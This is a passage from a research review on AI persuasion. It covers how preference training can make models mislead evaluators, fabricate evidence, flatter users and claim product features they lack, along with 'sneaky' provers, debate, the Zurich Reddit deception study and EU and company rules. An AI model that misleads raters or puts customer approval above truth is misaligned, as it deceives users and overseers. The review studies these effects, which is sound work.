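| 12 relevant claims or 4 | 12 persuade more | 12 persuade more |
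| False claims or true ones, with no chance to check | No difference | No difference |
| 8 irrelevant claims added to 4 relevant ones | No gain | Gain |
| Expert-sounding or plain language for the same claims | No gain | Gain |

Most of the existing evidence falls in the first two rows, where the accounts agree. Varying whether the claims are true would still be useful, because it would show whether a persuader loses anything by lying. Giving half the readers a search engine would show whether the answer changes when they can check the claims.

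The experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two halves of the sample, if ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for people's starting opinions. Testing whether one feature changes the effect of another by two points would take four times as many. Both numbers are far below the 76,977 people who took part in the 2025 study.

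None of the experiments described here independently varied the number of claims, their truth and their presentation. The instruction to fabricate barely changed how much of the text was true, and the ban on facts removed both the content and its informed appearance. Fan and colleagues varied the truth and presentation of their exam explanations, but not the number of claims, and they measured trust instead of belief. Cruz and Lombrozo came closest to testing the last row of the table when they replaced ordinary words with jargon. The jargon helped only circular explanations, so the answer may depend on how much information the rest of the message contains.

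## What happens when models are trained to convince

In the UK persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose replies from small open models, which made the models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Chatbot developers use reward models to train chatbots to give answers that people like. But people can like an answer without checking it, so this training may also make wrong answers more convincing.

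### How a preference becomes a habit

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then rambles on about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. To get useful answers, developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

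1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices.
3. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

The reward model turns scores into predicted choices with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. As an invented example, suppose someone asks whether bread goes stale faster in the fridge. A plain answer correctly says yes and scores 2. A polished one wrongly says no, gives three tidy reasons and scores 3. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the wrong answer is

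1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73, or 73%.

Nobody told the reward model to value polish. It learned from raters who didn't know about starch and chose the answer that looked better.

The third step can make the problem worse. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and a constant, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Under this rule, the model's best strategy is to give each answer with a probability proportional to

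original probability × exp(r ÷ β).

Suppose the original model gave the correct plain answer 90% of the time and the wrong polished one 10% of the time. If β is 0.25, the odds of the wrong answer become

(0.10 ÷ 0.90) × exp((3 − 2) ÷ 0.25) = 6.1,

which means that the trained model gives it 86% of the time. A weaker penalty would push this even higher. Raters who knew the answer would have made the same procedure favour the truth, so a great deal depends on what raters notice.

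### Errors that raters miss

Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 answers and another group rate the answers' overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

Their experiment with cautious and assertive answers suggests one reason. These are the shares of answers with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

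| Instruction | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 answers, 12 in 59 and 14 in 57, so the samples are small. Crowdworkers probably missed more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but the difference between assertive and ordinary answers could be due to chance.

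Ratings of assertiveness and quality were also strongly correlated (0.68). However, raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and people may call an answer persuasive just because it is good.

There is much less evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues call it preliminary. They found that at the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B. But the two models also differ in size, training data and developer, and two of the three researchers worked for Cohere, which makes Command.

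*Relying on the Unreliable* later examined the preference data that developers use for training and found that people were biased against answers that express uncertainty. This is evidence that raters reward confidence, the first step of the process, but it doesn't measure how much more confident the trained models become.

### More approval without more right answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks. Human evaluators judged the models' answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

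In the reading task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), and someone reading 250 words a minute would finish only about a fifth of it in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge programs written by DeepSeek-Coder 7B and could run their own tests.

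The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The other was trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar questions. The programming reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, rather than on human ratings. This imitated how the students checked code.

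| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

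Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly, in one case with made-up statistics. It also argued consistently for its wrong answers, while the original sometimes defended the other option. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' tests. As a check, the researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct, and these misled people far less.

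### A dispute about the cause

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the original study's code. During training, the software cut each story off so early that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward models weren't given the story at all. The language model therefore had little chance to learn the right answer, and the reward model could score only how plausible the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

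They then reran one of the three set-ups with full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy remained close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened stories therefore can't fully explain the original pattern. The older model or the lack of written reasoning may also have contributed, but the critics didn't test these separately.

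The programming task had a milder version of the problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

Wen's team told the critics that it had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often lack information too. But the original paper doesn't mention this limit, and the limit changes what the results mean. In the bread example, it would be like keeping the raters from finding out about starch and training a model that doesn't know about it either, so that only polish could raise the score.

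Human evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critique doesn't refute that result. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They dispute the claim that standard training produced the effect. The original experiment is still good evidence of what happens when a model can improve its arguments but not its answers.

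### Pleasing the customer

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the assistant did have the facts. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. In a simulated shop, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest one. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. This is how often Llama 3 8B said that the product had the feature:

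| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Each situation was equally common in the test. Before training, the assistant's information therefore supported about 73% of its positive claims:

87.5 ÷ (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8) = 0.73

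After training, the same calculation gave 39%, so the customer learned very little from a "yes". Meanwhile, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

The researchers also asked whether the model had lost track of the facts or had just stopped reporting them. They estimated its belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

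An index near 1 means that a model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs. Honest speakers and consistent liars both score near 0, because what they say depends on what they believe. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model's beliefs seem to have stayed fairly accurate, but its claims depended less on them.

Flowery but empty phrases became more common after training but had no reliable effect on how well customers' decisions turned out. Half-truths, such as mentioning a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its risks, were already harmful and became nearly twice as harmful after training. These labels come from an AI judge that matched the majority of human raters 70 to 90% of the time, but the raters barely agreed with one another.

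The models were small, and the reward did not depend on what happened after the sale. An obvious remedy is to ask customers for their ratings later. *RLHS* (2025), by members of the same group, had proposed a version of this in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before rating the advice.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for an audience instead of trying to satisfy a customer. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and were instructed to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members, who chose between pairs of texts. The researchers then trained each model on the winning texts. One of their two methods, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

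The table shows the results for text feedback. The third column shows how far the trained model's win rate against its original version was above the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4o judged which texts were harmful.

| Task and harm | Model | Extra wins | Harmful texts before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
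| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The abstract's figures are much more alarming because they are relative changes. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase on social media, from roughly 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The abstract also combines results from different models. It pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from a version of Qwen that was trained with the other method and gained only 2.4 points.

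Harm increased in most comparisons, but not in the last row, and the falsehoods explain little of the success. Llama's misleading sales pitches increased by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each extra one turned a 50% chance of winning into a certain win, this would account for less than 0.2 of the 5.9 extra points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better-chosen details, a more attractive style or exaggerations too slight for GPT-4o to count.

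Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original version's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated audience had predicted almost exactly that share. The test with real people didn't cover the campaign statements or social media posts.

### A flattering chatbot in public use

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model so flattering that it was unreliable (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly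 off.

Sharma and colleagues had already identified a likely cause. They analysed preference data from Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to score well on such preferences sometimes made it agree with the user instead of answering truthfully.

The GPT-4o update is better evidence than a laboratory experiment that this can happen in a real product, but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish ratings by paid annotators, who have instructions and some reason to check an answer, from ratings by users, who may just be pleased with it. A thumbs-up button is more like the satisfaction score in the simulated shop than like a careful comparison of two answers.

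### A checker or an opponent

Training a model to convince somebody doesn't always make the truth harder to find. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a smaller model could check. They rewarded a "helpful" version of the solver for correct solutions that the smaller model accepted, and a "sneaky" version for wrong solutions that it accepted. After each round, they retrained the smaller model on both kinds of solution.

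As training went on, people working under time limits became better at judging the helpful model's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky model's. The same procedure therefore produced both clearer proofs and more deceptive ones, and getting the clearer ones depended on rewarding the helpful model only when it was right. That is easy in school maths, where every problem has a known answer, but political questions and the sexism interviews have no known answers to check against.

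Another approach gives the persuader an opponent. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story. The judge couldn't read the story, but could see which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate.

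The comparison with 60% exaggerates what the opponent contributes, because those judges had neither arguments nor quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) has a fairer comparison, using human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But debate doesn't always help, as an earlier experiment found (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

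An opponent can change which answer raters prefer. If the opponent explains about the starch, the polished answer's score in the bread example might fall from 3 to 1. Raters would then prefer it to the plain answer only 27% of the time, and a model trained on their choices would do better by telling the truth. This works only if the raters can follow the objection or check a quotation. Most chatbot users are in a similar position to Wen's evaluators, who had the passage but too little time to read it, and had nobody arguing for the other answer.

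### Adjusting for style

Developers can also try to remove the influence of style from the ratings. In 2024, Chatbot Arena began publishing rankings that adjust for the length of answers and their use of headings, lists and bold text. The method adds a term for each feature to the formula for people's choices. With length alone, it becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + b × (length of A − length of B)))),

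where s is the score without the effect of length, and b is how much each extra word helps. The statistical model estimates both from a large number of votes.

In the bread example, suppose the polished answer is 200 words longer and each extra word adds 0.0075 to the score. Length then accounts for 1.5 of its 3 points. After the adjustment, the polished answer scores 1.5 against 2 for the plain one, and the predicted chance that people prefer it drops from 73% to 38%.

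As in the comparisons of human and machine texts, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of facts. If people liked a longer answer for its facts, adjusting for length penalises it for being informative. The adjustment also does nothing about false claims in answers of ordinary length, and it corrects a ranking without changing how any model writes.

Developers can apply a similar idea during training. *ODIN* (2024) splits the reward into a part that tracks length and a part that doesn't, and trains the language model only on the part that doesn't. Length is a reasonable first target, because Singhal and colleagues found that a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site wrote longer but worse answers. Confidence would be harder to remove this way, because a reward model would have to distinguish how confident an answer sounds from how confident it should be.

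### When language models are the judges

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models judge texts instead. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared model judgments with human ones on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the role of the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

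The models agreed with the posters only slightly more than chance, with kappas from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with one another considerably more. The researchers then related features of the replies to success with each kind of judge. An odds ratio above 1 means replies with more of the feature succeeded more often.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, people | Odds ratio, models |
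|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that differ from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not reliable) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not reliable) | 0.90 |
| Lists and similar formatting | 1.06 (not reliable) | 1.05 |

People and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links. The clearest difference was that replies with new material were more likely to succeed with people but less likely to succeed with models. The odds ratios for formatting were almost identical, despite the abstract's claim that models favour it more than people do. The formatting result was statistically significant for models and narrowly missed the threshold for people.

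The finding that models undervalue emotional appeals is also uncertain. Replies that relied on emotion alone succeeded 42% of the time with people and 24% with models, but there were only about 60 such replies, roughly 1% of the total.

The low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that models are poor judges. Each human result is one poster's reaction, and other people might have found it just as hard to predict, but Chen and colleagues didn't ask any to try.

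GPT-4o mini, which agreed least with the posters, was also the simulated audience in El and Zou's experiment, where it predicted the result for the sales pitches almost exactly. An average preference between two product descriptions is probably much easier to predict than whether one person will give up an opinion. Training a model on such judgements about arguments would risk rewarding replies that repeat the reader's own words, although the replies that changed people's minds tended to add something new.

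## Persuasive AI text in real use, and the rules on it

Three essays from the autumn of 2026 accept that models persuade people in experiments but doubt that they have much influence elsewhere. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) guesses that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in the US midterm elections and on social media and found none.

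The essays use "persuasion" in different senses. Simon means giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which he distinguishes from manipulation. Linch includes deception, building relationships, capturing attention and inventing religions. A model could win every typed debate and still rank low by that broader definition, so Linch's estimate contradicts the experiments less than it seems to.

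### Getting a hearing

Researchers pay people to read what a chatbot writes, which campaigns usually can't do. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study may not hold their opinions very strongly, and that they trust the chatbot by default.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat reaching people and persuading them as separate steps. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, Claude raised support by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In a second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second campaign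 advertisements, and slightly less persuasive on one of the two measures.

This weakens the claim in both Simon's and Tadepalli's essays that chatbots move voters more than political advertisements do. The claim comes from the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, which compared the effects of chatbots with the typical effects of advertisements in other research, whereas Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to either a chatbot or advertisements. However, Chen and colleagues told their chatbot to build rapport, show compassion and write at an eighth-grade level. The guidelines they list don't include the instruction that worked best in the UK experiments, which was to use facts and evidence, so a different style might have beaten the advertisements.

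Simon also cites their estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter (the preprint gives $48 to $74), compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. These figures come from a simulation and include the cost of reaching people. According to the paper, however, traditional methods are much easier to scale up.

The fading of a persuasive effect matters less for an election than for lasting beliefs, since a campaign can talk to people shortly before they vote. Competing messages may matter more than fading. In the American election experiment, the chatbots for both candidates moved the other side's supporters towards their candidate. The Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Each participant heard from only one side, and a voter who heard from both might end up close to where they started.

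### What campaigns tried

Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the 2026 midterms. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports an estimate that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. More than 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted 164 such ads.

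These figures are weak evidence about persuasive writing. The advertisements NHPR describes are videos, such as one with Democrats in Greek costume plotting inside a Trojan horse, and a Democratic strategist said they failed because they were absurd. The losses also don't prove the advertisements failed, because the candidates might have done worse without them.

Tadepalli argues that effective AI messages would have helped Republicans beat their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. A large late swing towards Republicans would probably have been visible, though a small one could have been hidden by other causes of polling error. The last polls would already have reflected any earlier persuasion.

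Text-message chatbots are closer to the experiments. CBS News reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with his chatbot. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, a firm that trains such chatbots, says 10 to 20% of people who reply stay engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli applies that figure to Parsi's campaign, but Santalucia was speaking about people who reply in general. Vector reports more than 3 million texts and 35,000 conversations in total, a rate of about 1.2%.

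In the first tuition experiment, support for the policy rose by about 13 percentage points. If Parsi's conversations had worked equally well, he would have gained

400 × 0.13 = 52 supporters,

or about one for every 440 texts. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would add another 52. Raising the share of people who reply from 1.7% to 5% would add nearly 100. The real gain was probably smaller than 52, because choosing a candidate involves more than one policy.

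Campaigns may also be using a less persuasive style than the best one in the experiments. Vector trained its chatbots in deep canvassing, which did worse in the UK experiments than a simple instruction to be persuasive. Another firm, Convos.ai, restricts its chatbots to material from the campaign, which should prevent some errors but also limits the facts they can offer. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes chatbots that campaigns trained to sound like the candidate.

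An empathetic style might still suit text messages, because strangers can stop replying at any time. Santalucia, a vendor, described a woman who texted with a chatbot for at least half an hour and then told it about her parents' racism, which she said she had never shared with anyone. The story is about keeping someone talking rather than changing their vote.

None of these campaigns or firms has reported comparing two writing styles, so we can't tell from their data whether tone, sentence structure or the quality of the argument mattered. Vector has enough conversations to run such a comparison. If it randomly split 35,000 of them between two styles and a tenth of the people answered a survey afterwards, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points in support.

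Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation's content spreads. The scale doesn't measure whether the content convinces anyone, and OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught. Still, some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying, which supports the argument about attention.

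### People who ask for an answer

The attention problem largely disappears when people start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him it shouldn't manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by his own criteria.

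Rafael Batista, a researcher quoted in the article, worries that a chatbot may select information that supports what the user already thinks. Users could then "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". He didn't measure this in voters, but longer explanations had a similar effect in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

Election results would be a poor way to detect such an effect. According to survey figures in the article, about half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them. That is roughly a fifth of adults. Suppose all of them asked about the election, voted at the same rate as everyone else, and 3 in 100 switched to the same party because of the answers. That party's share of the vote would rise by

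0.21 × 0.03 = 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points. Its lead would grow by up to 1.3 points, which could easily go unnoticed when polls are wrong by four. If different answers pushed people in different directions, the total might not change at all.

Outsiders also can't see most of these conversations. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) contrasts them with public campaigns, which journalists can expose. The same article claims that personalised content is 65% more persuasive, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.4 points that personal information added in the UK experiments. Difficulty observing an effect isn't evidence that it exists, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run those experiments, describes the real-world impact as uncertain.

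NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have caused someone to miss a deadline or skip a step. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated about a third of the time, and ChatGPT's about a tenth of the time.

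Anthropic objected that the researchers had partly tested Claude through its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said its own comparison found similar results in the web version. In one example, Claude answered a Michigan voter's question with registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Tim Chambers, whose firm did the research, called chatbots' answers "very authoritative, very convincing", but the study counted errors and didn't test whether readers believed the answers.

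### The Reddit experiment

The closest thing to a field experiment on written arguments took place on the forum ChangeMyView. Over about four months from November 2024, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 machine-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary users. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to guess the original poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from that person's earlier posts. They counted how often posters awarded a "delta", the forum's mark for a reply that changed their view.

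Their unpublished draft claimed that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. Linch reports that the accounts reached the 98th percentile of users, compared with about the 78th for GPT-4o when OpenAI's contractors rated its arguments in a similar task. This comparison can't show that models are more persuasive outside the laboratory, because a delta records a poster's change of view, while the contractors were judging quality. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's ratings for this reason.

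The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Users hadn't consented, and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Some of the accounts had claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment before posting it and that telling users would have made the study impossible. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

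The results would deserve little weight even without the ethical problems. The full study never went through peer review. The team also didn't randomly assign posters to human or machine replies, so the AI accounts may have chosen easier posts or answered sooner than people did. A delta is a public sign that a poster's view has changed, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

The headline result also doesn't separate the effect of the accounts' invented identities from the effect of good prose. In the interviews about sexism, readers gave extra weight to lived experience, and the accounts exploited that kind of trust.

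Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who misuse AI will lie too. That is a fair point about the setting, but the comparison with human users is still flawed. ChangeMyView also attracts people who have asked for counterarguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about persuading people who haven't.

### The EU AI Act

Suppose a chatbot gives a European voter the wrong registration deadline in a clear, confident paragraph, with a plausible reason for the date. The voter believes the answer and registers too late, though nobody intended to deceive them.

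Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation has several conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
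3. They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The wrong deadline could meet the third condition and perhaps the second. It probably fails the first, because an honest error isn't a purposefully deceptive technique. Under the Act's introductory text, a company need not intend the *harm*, but the description of the technique still includes the word "purposefully". A company that knowingly trained a model to sound convincing whether or not it was right would be a harder case.

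It is also doubtful that the fourth condition is met. The introductory text mainly describes significant harm as harm to health or financial interests, and a lost vote doesn't fit easily under either. A false explanation about a medicine is more likely to qualify, though it would still have to meet the first condition.

The Act's disclosure duties, in Article 50, apply from 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text must mark it in a way software can detect, except where the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user wrote. A 2026 amendment gives companies extra time to add these marks if their systems were already on the market.

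An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it. The rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, and there are exceptions for law enforcement.

None of these duties requires the text to be true. The chatbot could identify itself as an AI, correctly mark its answer as AI-generated and still give the wrong deadline. If a local newspaper reviewed the paragraph, missed the error and published it under its own responsibility, it wouldn't have to tell readers that an AI had written it. Disclosure might make some readers more careful, but the experiments on labels mostly measured what readers thought of the author, not whether they believed the claims.

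American rules on political AI are narrower. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, according to NHPR, but not all of these laws require disclaimers. CBS News reports that most states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI. Neither kind of rule covers unintentional errors in answers that people request from an AI.

### Company policies

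AI companies have two kinds of relevant policy. Frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and other documents describe how models should behave or what users may do with them. The companies revise both kinds often, so the dates in the table matter.

| Company | Persuasion in the safety framework | Rule closest to the wrong deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed as a tracked risk in April 2025 | Its Model Spec tells models to avoid factual errors and express uncertainty |
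| Google DeepMind | "Harmful manipulation" added in September 2025 | Google's use policy bans misleading claims about democratic processes made in order to deceive |
| Anthropic | No threshold in the 2025 versions, which called persuasion too poorly understood | Claude's constitution of January 2026 asks it not to convey more confidence than it has |

OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind did the opposite, setting a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. One wrong deadline would fall far short of that threshold, although the same error in millions of conversations might raise the question of whether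 the scale was large enough.

Google's use policy wouldn't cover the error either, because it applies only when someone intends to deceive. The rules on accuracy and confidence do apply. OpenAI's instruction to avoid factual errors covers the wrong deadline regardless of intent, but it is a goal for the model's behaviour and can't guarantee a correct answer.

Whether an answer breaks Anthropic's rule depends on what the model "believes". A confident answer would break the rule if Claude's internal confidence in the date was low, but the same paragraph would comply if Claude was confidently wrong, even though the voter would still miss the deadline.
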